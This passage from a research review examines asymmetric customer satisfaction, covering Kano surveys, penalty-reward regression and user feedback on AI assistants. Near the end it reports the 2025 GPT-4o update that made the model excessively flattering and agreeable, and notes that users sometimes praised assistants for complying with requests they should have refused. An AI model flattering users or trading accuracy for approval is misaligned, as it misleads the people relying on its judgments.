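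Chapman and Callegaro also used their data to estimate how many respondents a Kano survey needs. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and counted how often each feature was placed in its usual category. The touch screen and cable-free charging were placed there about 94% of the time with 10 people. The camera was placed there 50% of the time with 10 people, 65% with 50, 77% with 100 and 85% with 200. Chapman and Callegaro wanted at least 80% for every feature, so they recommend a minimum of 200 respondents.

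That number depends entirely on the camera, whose leading category was only six percentage points ahead of the next. A feature with a smaller gap would need more people, and one with a large gap far fewer. Samoylov proposes reporting the two leading categories. Chapman and Callegaro would report the share in every category, which is even better because it also shows the size of the gap.

### Comparisons with other measures

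Stable answers can still be wrong, so researchers have compared the questionnaire with other ways of classifying attributes. Witell and Löfgren (2007), in *Classification of quality attributes*, asked 430 people about an online service and classified its attributes by four methods: the usual five-answer questionnaire, a three-answer version, direct sorting, and a grid combining two measures of importance. An attribute's category depended on the method. Grapentine reports a similar finding by MacDonald and colleagues, in which respondents' sorting of attributes did not match the questionnaire's results.

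Reviews of the wider literature are no more encouraging. Chapman and Callegaro summarise Mikulić's review of 46 papers, which found no consensus on how to assign the categories and no confirmation that the different methods agree. According to a later review of 147 papers, too many researchers apply the questionnaire without asking what their results mean for the theory.

Comparisons with importance ratings look better. In five of Jago's studies, each with about 300 people, the share who would be unhappy without a feature correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93 with the feature's rated importance. Mkpojiogu and Hashim (2016), in *Understanding the relationship between Kano model's customer satisfaction scores and self-stated requirements*, compared Kano scores with importance ratings for a proposed website about Ebola. Importance correlated at 0.91 with the Better coefficient and 0.81 with the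 size of the Worse coefficient. But the study had only 50 respondents and, more seriously, only five features, so chance could easily account for the 0.81 correlation.

Jago's results suggest that the question about a feature's absence measures something real. They don't confirm the Kano categories, because people can find a must-be feature and a one-dimensional feature equally important. Confirming the categories would require evidence that satisfaction falls when a must-be feature fails and barely rises when it works.

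### What this means for the surveys of assistants

The reliability of a Kano result depends more on how far the top category leads the second than on the number of respondents. Car and Šimunić surveyed 228 travellers, well above the recommended minimum, but for voice search "must-be" led "indifferent" by only four people. In a sample this size, chance typically moves such a gap by about 12 people, so a second survey could easily reverse the result. For data privacy, the top category's lead among the Chinese researchers was large enough to hold up even in a very small sample.

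Confusion between "like" and "expect" probably leads surveys to find too few must-be attributes. If the Chinese researchers confused the two, some of their seven one-dimensional functions may be things they take for granted. But privacy came out as must-be despite any such confusion.

The comparison also makes the figures from Kong and colleagues look stranger. They report a Better coefficient of no more than 0.15 for any of their must-be functions, but even the touch screen had one of 0.26, because a fair number of people will say they like something they take for granted. Kong and colleagues may have had more attentive respondents than a quick online survey gets, and their questions may have been worded more clearly.

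Translation could also make the questionnaire less reliable. In *Must-be or not must-be?*, Latta counted reverse and contradictory answers in a survey of 1,114 people in medical fields across 12 countries. These made up 11% of answers in one Far Eastern country and 53% in another. Some reverse answers are sincere rather than confused, but Latta suggests treating a share above 20% as a warning. The figure was 8% for the travel chatbot, and Kong and colleagues did not publish theirs.

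### What could replace it

Chapman and Callegaro would keep Kano's idea of two dimensions and change the questions. One option is to measure each dimension on its own rating scale. For a new phone cable, people would rate how appealing they find its speed, from "not at all" to "extremely", and then how concerned they are about its incompatibility with older cables.

The other option uses MaxDiff, also called best–worst scaling. Respondents see a few features at a time and pick the most and the least important. After enough choices, the researcher can give every feature a score. The method works well for long lists because respondents can't call everything important. A rating scale or a second MaxDiff exercise then supplies the other dimension.

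The cable example uses questions about a benefit and a drawback, so it would need some adapting to measure satisfaction asymmetry. Nayebi and Ruhe (2019) come closer in *Asymmetric Release Planning*, asking how satisfied a person would be to receive a feature and how dissatisfied they would be not to receive it, each on a nine-point scale. In their made-up example, a video service has room for three of nine new features. The three that add the most satisfaction add 27 points, but leaving out the other six causes 46 points of dissatisfaction. Three entirely different features best limit dissatisfaction, reducing it to 25 points, but they add only 6 points of satisfaction.

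Nayebi and Ruhe also describe a version of Kano's questionnaire that accepts several answers. Someone who both likes and expects a feature, and would dislike its absence, counts as half one-dimensional and half must-be. That seems a sensible way to treat the people who switched in the repeat test. *Requirements classification in Kano Model from strict categories to satisfaction and dissatisfaction* similarly replaces the categories with two numbers for each requirement, its potential to satisfy and its potential to dissatisfy.

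Chapman and Callegaro did not test their alternatives against Kano's questionnaire, so the case for them rests on general survey practice. MaxDiff has a drawback here because its scores are relative. It could show that users care more about real citations than about a friendly tone, but not whether they would accept an answer with an invented citation. Even two MaxDiff exercises, one about pleasure and one about annoyance, would produce scores with no common unit, so they could not show whether a failure lowers satisfaction more than a success raises it. Separate rating scales for satisfaction and dissatisfaction come closer to allowing that comparison, provided people mean the same degree by "very high" on both.

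Grapentine recommends conjoint analysis instead. In a conjoint study, people judge whole products that differ in several features, and the researcher works out how much each level of each feature contributed to those judgments. This puts poor, adequate and excellent performance on the same scale, so the researcher could see if the curve flattens out. Conjoint analysis costs more than a Kano survey, and when people only choose between products, it doesn't show whether any of the products would have satisfied them.

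## Asymmetry in ratings of products and services after use

Kano's questionnaire asks people to imagine having or lacking a feature. Researchers can avoid the hypothetical question by asking customers to rate something they have just used, both overall and attribute by attribute, and then analyzing how the attribute ratings relate to the overall rating. Most surveys of this kind find some attributes that lower overall satisfaction more when rated badly than they raise it when rated well. However, the usual analysis tends to exaggerate this difference and can produce one where none exists.

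### Penalties and rewards

An ordinary regression gives each attribute a single weight. In the market researcher Rajan Sambandam's hotel example, room cleanliness has a weight of 0.44, so one extra point for cleanliness goes with 0.44 extra points of overall satisfaction, whether the room improves from terrible to bad or from good to excellent. Such a model can't show an asymmetry even if guests feel one.

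Penalty–reward contrast analysis, which Brandt introduced in 1987, gives each attribute two weights. The researcher turns every rating into two indicators. The first is 1 if the rating is very low and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the rating is very high and 0 otherwise. The equation is

overall satisfaction = b₀ + Σ (pᵢ · lowᵢ + rᵢ · highᵢ) + error,

where the sum runs over all the attributes. The penalty pᵢ is the change in overall satisfaction that goes with a very low rating of attribute i instead of a middling one, when the other ratings stay the same. The reward rᵢ is the change that goes with a very high rating. A must-be attribute should have a large penalty and almost no reward, and an attractive attribute the opposite.

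*Asymmetric effects of wellness destination and wellness facility attributes on tourist satisfaction*, by Mikulić, Šerić and Krešić, applied the method to 1,331 visitors to spas and wellness hotels in Croatia. The visitors rated each attribute from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). Cleanliness of the facility had a penalty of −1.712 and a reward of 0.009. If a visitor who found everything middling had an overall satisfaction of 5.5, very poor cleanliness would lower it to about 3.8, while excellent cleanliness would leave it at about 5.5. The atmosphere of the surrounding destination had a penalty of −0.077 and a reward of 0.238, so a very poor atmosphere would lower the same visitor's satisfaction to about 5.4 and an excellent one would raise it to about 5.7. Cleanliness therefore looks like a must-be attribute and atmosphere like an attractive one, although atmosphere has little effect either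 way.

Researchers often summarise the two weights in an index, which *Evaluating caregivers' service quality perceptions* also uses for dementia care:

index = (r − |p|) / (r + |p|).

It runs from −1, when an attribute has only a penalty, to 1, when it has only a reward.

| Attribute in the Croatian survey | Penalty | Reward | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | −1.712 | 0.009 | −0.99 |
| Innovative offerings | −0.165 | 0.014 | −0.84 |
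| Staff politeness | −0.947 | 0.209 | −0.64 |
| Beauty of nature and scenery | −1.122 | 0.300 | −0.58 |
| Punctual appointments | −1.195 | 0.425 | −0.48 |
| Restaurants, cafes and bars | −0.203 | 0.291 | 0.18 |
| Atmosphere of the destination | −0.077 | 0.238 | 0.51 |

The index does not show how much an attribute matters. Innovative offerings score almost as low as cleanliness, but their penalty is a tenth as large.

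### What the surveys found

Mikulić and colleagues report results for 25 attributes. Fourteen had a clearly larger penalty than reward, four were roughly balanced, two had a larger reward, and five had no statistically significant effect. The paper's labels are less reliable than its coefficients. The paper puts natural beauty, with an index of −0.58, in its most negative class, which is for indices of −0.6 or below. The quality of individual treatments has an index of 1.16, which should be impossible. This happened because the penalty came out very slightly positive.

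The result also depends on the attribute in other settings. Füller, Matzler and Faullant, in *Asymmetric effects in customer satisfaction*, surveyed 2,526 snowboarders at 51 resorts in four Alpine countries. Waiting time affected overall satisfaction when snowboarders were unhappy with it but had no significant effect when they were happy with it. Restaurants and bars mattered about equally in both cases. *The asymmetric effect of website attribute performance on satisfaction* reports a survey of 515 web portal users, in which poor ratings for reliable information, access to the system and ease of use had more effect than good ones.

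Some of the best-known research concerns cars and health care. According to Stöcker and Nasseri's *Penalty Reward Contrast Analysis (PRCA) for Categorizing Service Components* (2020), Mittal and colleagues concluded in 1998 that overall satisfaction becomes less sensitive to an attribute as its performance improves. Anderson and Mittal reviewed the subject in 2000, adding examples from commercial surveys. According to *Chain of Love*, Rice Business' summary of that review for managers, a car's safety and reliability can prevent dissatisfaction without adding much satisfaction, while interior styling and branding can do the reverse. This matches Kano's theory, but a review of earlier work shouldn't count as another independent test.

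Sambandam describes research on toothpaste in which whitening teeth showed the opposite asymmetry, with a positive effect more than twice its negative effect.

### Why ratings near the top can mislead

Satisfied customers usually dominate satisfaction surveys. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) analysed more than 170,000 online chats with Samsung's customer service. Few customers left a rating, and their ratings were overwhelmingly positive. Park and colleagues trained a model to estimate satisfaction from the text of a chat, and its estimates suggest that most customers who left no rating would have given a lower one.

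When ratings bunch near the top, the overall scale can fail to record how satisfied the happiest customers are. Suppose customers would give poor, middling and excellent service ratings of 4, 6.5 and 9 on a scale with no upper limit. Compared with middling service, the loss from poor service and the gain from excellent service are both 2.5 points. On a seven-point scale, the happiest customers can only answer 7, so the measured penalty is −2.5 and the measured reward is 0.5. This ceiling effect makes a one-dimensional attribute look more like a must-be one.

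The indicators can create an asymmetry even without a ceiling. Suppose each extra point for an attribute, on a scale from 1 to 7, adds exactly 0.3 points of overall satisfaction. Only a 1 counts as very low and only a 7 as very high. If most of the remaining ratings are 5s and 6s, they may average 5.5. A rating of 1 is then 4.5 points below that average, while a 7 is 1.5 points above it. The penalty is therefore −1.35 and the reward 0.45, a ratio of three to one, although the true relationship is linear.

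Mikulić and colleagues think that so many attributes in Croatia had larger penalties because wellness tourists have high expectations. The unequal distances could explain much of the pattern without any asymmetry in how the tourists felt, but they can't easily explain why cleanliness had almost no reward. A ceiling on overall satisfaction can't easily explain it either. The ceiling applies to every attribute of the facility, and punctual appointments still had a reward of 0.425.

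Stöcker and Nasseri point out that surveys miss many dissatisfied customers who have already left, and cite research in which 50% to 80% of dissatisfied customers never complained. Estimates of the penalty then rest on a small number of low ratings. If the customers who stayed after a failure are those who minded it least, the survey will also underestimate the penalty, a bias in the opposite direction to those from the ceiling and the unequal distances.

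### When one impression colours every rating

A customer's general impression can affect their ratings of individual attributes, which researchers call a halo effect. For example, a visitor who is furious about a missed massage may also give the changing rooms the lowest mark. Some of the anger about the massage may then appear in the regression as a penalty for dirt. A visitor's delight can inflate the rewards in the same way, so a halo effect produces asymmetry only when it is stronger on one side. This could happen if anger affects more ratings than pleasure does, or if delighted visitors have already reached the top of the overall scale.

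Büschken, Otter and Allenby (2013), in *The Dimensionality of Customer Satisfaction Survey Responses and Implications for Driver Analysis*, argue that regression is only appropriate when people form their overall judgment from their judgments of the attributes. They developed a model that separates these answers from ones that reflect only a general impression (a halo effect). They applied it to surveys about hospitals, an academic programme, smartphones and theme parks, and found that sound conclusions depended critically on this separation. *Do We Halo or Form?* (2011) reports that a similar model, applied to two sets of satisfaction data, increased the estimated effects of attributes. Halo effects can therefore hide real influences as well as create false ones.

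*Improving the measurement of customer satisfaction* (2001) found a weaker halo effect when customers rated a service straight after using it than when they rated it later. According to *Halo in customer satisfaction measures* (2003), the effect is worst for services with many attributes that are ambiguous or hard for customers to verify. The factual accuracy of an AI assistant would be one such attribute.

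When attribute ratings rise and fall together, it is also hard to separate their effects in a regression, and using two indicators per attribute makes this harder. To address this, Sambandam uses an ordinary regression to find the important attributes, then examines each one's penalty and reward separately. This makes the individual estimates more stable but removes the adjustment for the other attributes, so the missed massage could distort the penalty for dirty changing rooms even more.

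### How the cut-offs change the category

Researchers must also decide which ratings count as low and high. Stöcker and Nasseri tested three common choices on ratings from 319 customers who had ordered from an online retailer by telephone. The customers had rated the ordering process from 1 (much worse than expected) to 5 (much better than expected).

| Low ratings | High ratings | Penalty | Reward | Category |
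|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | −0.685 | 0.333 | One-dimensional |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | −0.776 | 0.328 | One-dimensional |
| 1 | 5 | −1.260 | 0.344 | Attractive |

The last result makes little sense, because telephone ordering counts as attractive even though its penalty is almost four times its reward. This version of the method ignores any coefficient that isn't statistically significant, and the estimate of the penalty was too uncertain to pass that test. The method therefore treated a lack of evidence about unhappy customers as evidence that poor service didn't bother them. The first two results are questionable as well, because an attribute whose penalty is twice its reward still counts as one-dimensional if both are significant.

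At least 11 of the retailer's service components, including telephone ordering, changed category depending on the cut-offs. Delivery information in the catalogue, for example, could be classified as indifferent, attractive or one-dimensional.

Stöcker and Nasseri prefer to fit a curve through all five ratings. For telephone ordering, the curve rises by 1.13 points per step at the bottom of the scale and by about 0.2 near the top. They interpret this pattern as a sign of a must-be attribute, but their summary of results lists telephone ordering as one-dimensional. Fitting a curve avoids arbitrary cut-offs, but the steepest part of the curve still depends on the few customers who gave low ratings.

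*Renovation priorities for old residential districts based on resident satisfaction*, a survey in Xi'an, China, uses the bottom and top quarters of the scores instead, which puts plenty of people in both groups. But if most residents like their neighbourhood, many in the bottom quarter may be fairly content, so the analysis could miss the effect of a real failure.

Another common mistake is to compare standardised coefficients, which depend on how many people gave each rating. Suppose 2% of customers rate an attribute very low, with a penalty of −1.4, and 40% rate it very high, with a reward of 0.4. Standardising would make the two effects look equally strong, because so few customers gave the low rating. Mikulić and Prebežac, in *Using dummy regression to explore asymmetric effects in tourist satisfaction*, warn against using standardised coefficients to judge asymmetry.

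Mikulić and Prebežac reviewed five ways to assign Kano categories in 2011. They consider penalty–reward analysis useful for measuring an attribute's effect on overall satisfaction but questionable for assigning categories. They don't recommend the importance grid, which compares how important customers say an attribute is with how strongly it predicts their satisfaction. Matzler and Sauerwein had found that the grid and penalty–reward analysis gave different results for a hospital's IT department. Mikulić and Prebežac regard the analysis of complaints and compliments as valid for Kano's theory, though possibly unreliable.

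### One scale or two

All these analyses place overall satisfaction on a single scale. *Beyond the bipolar* (2025), a review in *Frontiers in Psychology*, argues that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are separate feelings that can coexist, as Herzberg believed and as Chapman and Callegaro's factor analysis of Kano answers weakly suggested. In its example, a customer whose outstanding meal arrives 45 minutes late might report a satisfaction of 9 out of 10 with the food and a dissatisfaction of 8 out of 10 with the delivery. A single rating would fall near the middle and hide this difference. This is a good argument against asking only for an overall rating, but separate ordinary ratings of the food and the delivery would also preserve the difference, so the example doesn't show that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are separate feelings.

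The review also tests the idea on data from 214 technology users, who rated their satisfaction and dissatisfaction separately and also on a single scale. A one-factor model fitted better than a two-factor model, scoring 0.96 against 0.90 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. But this is weak evidence for either model, because two such models of the same answers would normally differ by one degree of freedom. These differ by 17, so they were probably fitted to different sets of answers.

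The review relies more on the correlation between satisfaction and dissatisfaction, which was −0.48. The two could be simple opposites and still have a correlation this far from −1, because each question covers only half of the range. Everyone who is at all satisfied can give the same answer, "not at all", to the question about dissatisfaction. If people's feelings lay on a single scale, in a bell curve centred on neutral, and each question recorded only its own half, the correlation would be about −0.47.

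Separate scores for satisfaction and dissatisfaction also explained an extra 5% of the variation in whether people intended to keep using the technology. Two scores allow a model to weight dissatisfaction differently from satisfaction, but a bent curve on a single scale could produce the same improvement.

Reports of mixed feelings are better evidence. According to the review, some people who chose the middle of the single scale said they had both positive and negative feelings, which a neutral rating does not show. The review also describes research by Morrison and colleagues that followed 351 students for six months and found that changes in well-being were only weakly related to changes in distress. But that research concerned mental health, where positive and negative feelings may vary more independently than they do in judgments of a product.

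Zhao and Tay, cited in the review, defend a single scale for well-being and argue that it is consistent with people reporting moderate amounts of both positive and negative feelings. A stronger test for products would be whether people can be both very satisfied and very dissatisfied with the same attribute. Without such a test, two separate scales remain unproven, but a single rating clearly loses information about mixed experiences.

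### How much depends on the attribute and the setting

Streukens and de Ruyter (2004), in *Reconsidering Nonlinearity and Asymmetry in Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Models*, found that asymmetric models explained customers' judgments no better than straight-line models in three retail service settings. This seriously challenges the idea that asymmetry matters everywhere, but it doesn't rule out large penalties for rare failures. If 3 customers in 100 have a bad experience, a straight-line model can be wrong about all three and still fit the other 97 well.

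The size of an asymmetry also depends on how overall satisfaction is measured. *Asymmetric effects of WiFi on overall satisfaction* covers 3,210 hotels in 18 countries and finds asymmetries throughout, but the negative effects were larger when the measure accounted for the price paid. Guests may judge the same poor connection more harshly when they consider value for money.

Comparing group averages from different years, instead of following the same customers, can produce a difference that resembles loss aversion. Sambandam compared customers' satisfaction with a price in two annual surveys. Average overall satisfaction was 1.17 points lower among customers moderately satisfied with the price in the second year than among those highly satisfied with it in the first. It was only 0.79 points higher among those highly satisfied with the price in the second year than among those moderately satisfied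 with it in the first. The two figures differ entirely because customers with the same opinion of the price were, on average, about 0.2 points less satisfied overall in the second year. Sambandam acknowledges that following individual customers would be a better test.

The best evidence for a real asymmetry is that similar attributes behave similarly in different places. Waiting time mainly lowered satisfaction at the snowboard resorts, and at the spas, late appointments lowered satisfaction much more than punctual ones raised it. For the online retailer, accurate delivery times in the web shop were a must-be attribute under all three sets of cut-offs and on the fitted curve. Restaurants raised and lowered satisfaction by roughly equal amounts at the resorts and in the Croatian destinations. Bunched ratings alone would tend to tilt all of a survey's attributes in the same direction, and would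 be unlikely to make punctuality repeatedly asymmetric while leaving restaurants balanced.

There is therefore good reason to believe that some attributes of ordinary services, especially punctuality, mainly cause dissatisfaction. The size of the effect is much less certain, and it would be a mistake to apply a ratio from a Croatian spa to another service. Attractive attributes are rarer in these surveys, but they may be more common than the surveys show, because a customer who has given the highest overall rating cannot record further pleasure.

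## Asymmetry in reviews, feedback and conversations with assistants

Researchers who study AI assistants seldom have separate ratings for each attribute, like those from the Croatian spas. They usually infer satisfaction from reviews, forum posts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or the user's next message. These records contain plenty of dissatisfaction, and they suggest that false information annoys people more than a dull answer does. But they rarely show how pleased the same people are when the assistant does well, so they usually cover only the negative half of a satisfaction asymmetry.

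### Falling short of expectations and exceeding them

In *I Am Not Your Typical Chatbot*, Hong, Fischer and colleagues (2024) had 204 people talk to an improvising chatbot and report how useful and enjoyable they found it. Their summary of the results is awkwardly worded, but it seems to mean that people rated the chatbot lower on both counts when it fell short of their expectations than when it met them. People who found it better than expected did not enjoy it significantly more than those who got what they expected.

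An asymmetry would produce this pattern, but a small sample could too. With 204 people split across the outcomes, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain from exceeding expectations. Finding a significant loss and a non-significant gain also doesn't show that the loss is larger, because the two weren't compared directly. The experiment concerned the chatbot's overall performance, so it is closer to a test of loss aversion than of Kano's claim that attributes differ in how they affect satisfaction.

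### Which failures bother people most

For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 107 people to search their recent ChatGPT history for answers that had dissatisfied them. They submitted 511 answers, of which 377 remained after checks, all from GPT-3.5. Participants said what was wrong with each answer and rated their dissatisfaction with each problem from 1 (a little) to 10 (extremely).

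| Problem with the answer | Times reported | Average dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| False or inconsistent information | 83 | 6.52 |
| Refusal to answer | 27 | 6.37 |
| Unlawful, harmful or biased content | 4 | 6.25 |
| Disappointing format, tone or length | 106 | 6.14 |
| Misunderstanding what the user wanted | 168 | 5.56 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 107 | 5.09 |
| Unclear reasoning | 27 | 4.81 |

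Misunderstandings were the most common problem and false information the most severe. Kim and colleagues report a significant difference between only one pair of problems, false information and lack of originality. We would expect this if accuracy were a must-be attribute and originality an attractive one. However, the absence of an attractive attribute shouldn't cause any dissatisfaction, and people gave unoriginal answers an average of 5.09.

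The way Kim and colleagues collected the answers could explain that figure. Participants submitted only answers that had dissatisfied them, and earned £0.75 for each extra one, so the data leave out everyone who received a bland answer and didn't mind. The data also leave out reactions to accurate answers, so they can't show whether accuracy pleases users as much as errors annoy them, which would make accuracy a one-dimensional attribute.

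### Separate signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, studied both reactions in 50,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Their method, SPUR, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a sample of conversations and gives up to three ways in which each user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
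2. It condenses these into ten signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude and engagement, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as repetition and pointing out errors.
3. It scores a new conversation from 0 to 10 on each sign. The overall score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total.

All 20 signs correlated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two lists don't mirror each other, but this is weak evidence that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are separate scales, because Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two lists. SPUR's final subtraction also gives a point of dissatisfaction the same weight as a point of satisfaction, so the method assumes symmetry rather than testing it.

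With 400 training conversations, SPUR scored 75.4 out of 100 at predicting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A simple linear model that used no list of signs scored 73.3, so the separate lists added little accuracy, although they do help developers see why a user was unhappy. An off-the-shelf reward model scored only 52.7, and that figure must be a mistake, because the precision and recall reported beside it allow a score of 47.4 at most. The low score is weak evidence about pairwise training in general, because Lin and colleagues tested one fairly small model on a task it wasn't trained for.

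In one week of Copilot use, users gave more of their praise through thumbs ratings and more of their complaints in the messages they typed. Counting only the ratings would therefore make users seem happier than reading only the messages would.

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled about 110 conversations by hand. Some came from a site where people compare chatbots, and others from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Users rarely gave praise but often gave negative feedback, especially later in a conversation. From the fifth turn onwards, the researchers counted 85 of the 86 WildChat messages as feedback of some kind.

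That number is so high partly because Liu and colleagues count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. Their example is a user who asks the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot. This user may be happy with the plot, and SPUR counts some follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. The ratio of complaints to praise in chat logs therefore depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a complaint.

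### Complaints in reviews and on Reddit

Negative reactions are also more common than positive ones in much public writing about software. In *Automatically Classifying Kano Model Factors in App Reviews*, Binder, Vogt and colleagues (2023) sorted phone app reviews into Kano categories by hand. In one collection of 1,622 reviews, 68% concerned must-be features and 6% attractive ones, while in another of 6,070 the shares were 24% and 11%. The labels depend largely on how strongly the reviewer feels. A user who has given up on an app counts as evidence of a must-be feature, and one who recommends it over its rivals counts as evidence of an attractive one. The reviews do not show how either user would have felt if the feature had worked differently.

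For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI assistants from October 2022 to December 2025. A language model classified 38% of the posts that mentioned a single AI model as negative, 20% as positive and 42% as neutral. The researchers then compared the posts before and after each new release.

| Release | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
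|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

In four of these five cases, the negative share moved two or three times as far as the positive share. This doesn't show a satisfaction asymmetry of the same size, because negative posts were almost twice as common to begin with and so had more room to fall, and because a share of posts measures how many people complained rather than how unhappy they were. These cases are also some of the most distinctive releases, whereas OpenAI's releases on average raised the positive share by 0.9 points and lowered the negative share by 0.5.

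Many of the complaints were about the service rather than its answers. After the release of DeepSeek R1, large numbers of new users encountered errors and downtime. Access to the service is plausibly a must-be attribute, but, like data privacy, it is not a property of an answer's text.

### Whether attractive attributes become must-be

Kano's theory, as Binder and colleagues summarise it, also predicts that over time attractive features become one-dimensional and one-dimensional features become must-be. As people get used to a feature, having it should please them less and lacking it should bother them more.

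Hou, Yannou and colleagues (2020), in *Mining changes of user expectations over time from online reviews*, tested this on Amazon reviews of two generations of Kindle e-reader, sold from 2013 to 2015 and from 2015 to 2018. They picked 30 things that reviewers in both periods said they could or couldn't do, such as reading at night. For each, they estimated how much mentioning success or failure changed the odds of a higher star rating, compared with not mentioning the item. The number of must-be items rose from 10 to 14, and the number of attractive items fell from three to one. Applying their stated cut-offs to their published figures gives 8 and 12 must-be items instead, also a rise of four.

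These totals fit Kano's prediction, but the individual items fit it less well. The table shows the three items that were attractive in the first period. An effect of 0.69 doubles the odds of a higher rating, and one of −0.69 halves them.

| What the reviewer could or couldn't do | Effect of success, first → second period | Effect of failure, first → second period |
|---|---|---|
| Use the touch screen | 0.69 → −0.03 | 0.19 → −0.24 |
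| Travel with the Kindle | 0.79 → 1.10 | −0.08 → −0.84 |
| Carry books | 1.56 → 0.29 | 0.73 → 0.16 |

The touch screen and carrying books lost most of their positive effect on satisfaction, as Kano would expect. Part of the drop may be chance, since items that score unusually high in one period tend to score lower in the next. All three failure effects also moved in the predicted direction, but reviewers mentioned these failures so rarely that none of the changes is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. None of the three became must-be under the stated cut-offs. The second Kindle also had a much sharper screen, so changes in the product may explain some of the apparent change in expectations.

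Nyamsuren and Geum (2026) argue in *Beyond Kano* that the original categories are too static for ChatGPT. They find the topics in online reviews, measure the sentiment about each one and track both over time. They then sort attributes into eight types, such as "star performer", "critical concern" and "silent necessity". Letting an attribute change type makes sense for a product that changes every few months. But reviews are a poor place to look for a silent necessity, because people rarely write about what they take for granted. A fall in mentions could mean that users now expect a feature or that they have stopped caring about it. Kano's questions about a feature's presence and absence could show which.

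The Reddit posts contain two episodes that bear on Kano's prediction. The first is the release of GPT-4o in 2024, when posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme that Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured. OpenAI had demonstrated real-time voice and video features that most users couldn't yet use. People were therefore annoyed by the absence of features they had never had, which suggests that an announcement can raise expectations before people have got used to a feature.

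The second episode is the release of GPT-5 in 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Users complained of broken writing and coding routines, and some felt they had lost a companion. They had come to depend on GPT-4o and were upset to lose it, as Kano's model predicts. The model also predicts that having GPT-4o no longer pleased them, which looks doubtful for people so attached to it. Their reaction fits a one-dimensional attribute or loss aversion at least as well.

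The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the positive share barely changed. Rising expectations could explain only part of this, because over the last two of those years the negative share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27% and the positive share rose from about 20% to 35%. The people who post also change, so neither trend tracks how the same users' standards change. Chat logs may eventually allow a better test. *WildFeedback* (2024), which labels dissatisfaction in users' messages, has a separate label for users who think quality has declined compared with other assistants or tools they have used.

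### When approval and need diverge

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In a follow-up in early May, it said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

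A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs up, without noticing that the assistant didn't mention an obvious flaw. The rating then reflects the pleasant tone but not the omission. However, OpenAI's account concerns ratings of single answers and doesn't show that choices between two answers would have had the same effect, so it is not direct evidence about Bradley–Terry models.

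Feedback on Claude shows a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant might distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Users gave these conversations a higher proportion of thumbs up than conversations in general, and the pattern held across topics. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thanked the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused.

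These cases make a thumbs up hard to interpret. It may mean that the answer met the user's needs, or only that the user liked it at the time.

### Failures that nobody complains about

Many dissatisfied users say nothing. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, people made no attempt to fix about a third of the problems they reported. The paper reports that users eventually resolved 28% of problems, although its figures for how often they tried and succeeded imply 38%.

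In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test whether a computer could recognise a dissatisfied user from the next message. About 17.8% of the 824 messages followed an answer that had dissatisfied the user. On a measure where random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%, the best method scored about 33%. A model that read only the assistant's answer, not the user's reply, did almost as well, at 32%. Most dissatisfied users were much harder to spot than those who suddenly became terse, such as one who asked for an Instagram profile text and then replied with the single word "shorter".

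Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimate how often users don't comment on an assistant's failures. They had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. The most common pattern was that the user left. Other users accepted a confident wrong answer, or an answer to a slightly different question than the one they asked.

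The 79% needs careful interpretation because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no later chance to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Leaving is also ambiguous. In students' ChatGPT logs, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) finds that expressions of frustration were among the strongest signs that a student would stop, but that thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange.

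Potts and Sudhof also gave newer models 2,000 of the original prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. This is good evidence that assistants have improved, but no users saw the new answers, so the experiment can't show much about how people react when assistants fail.

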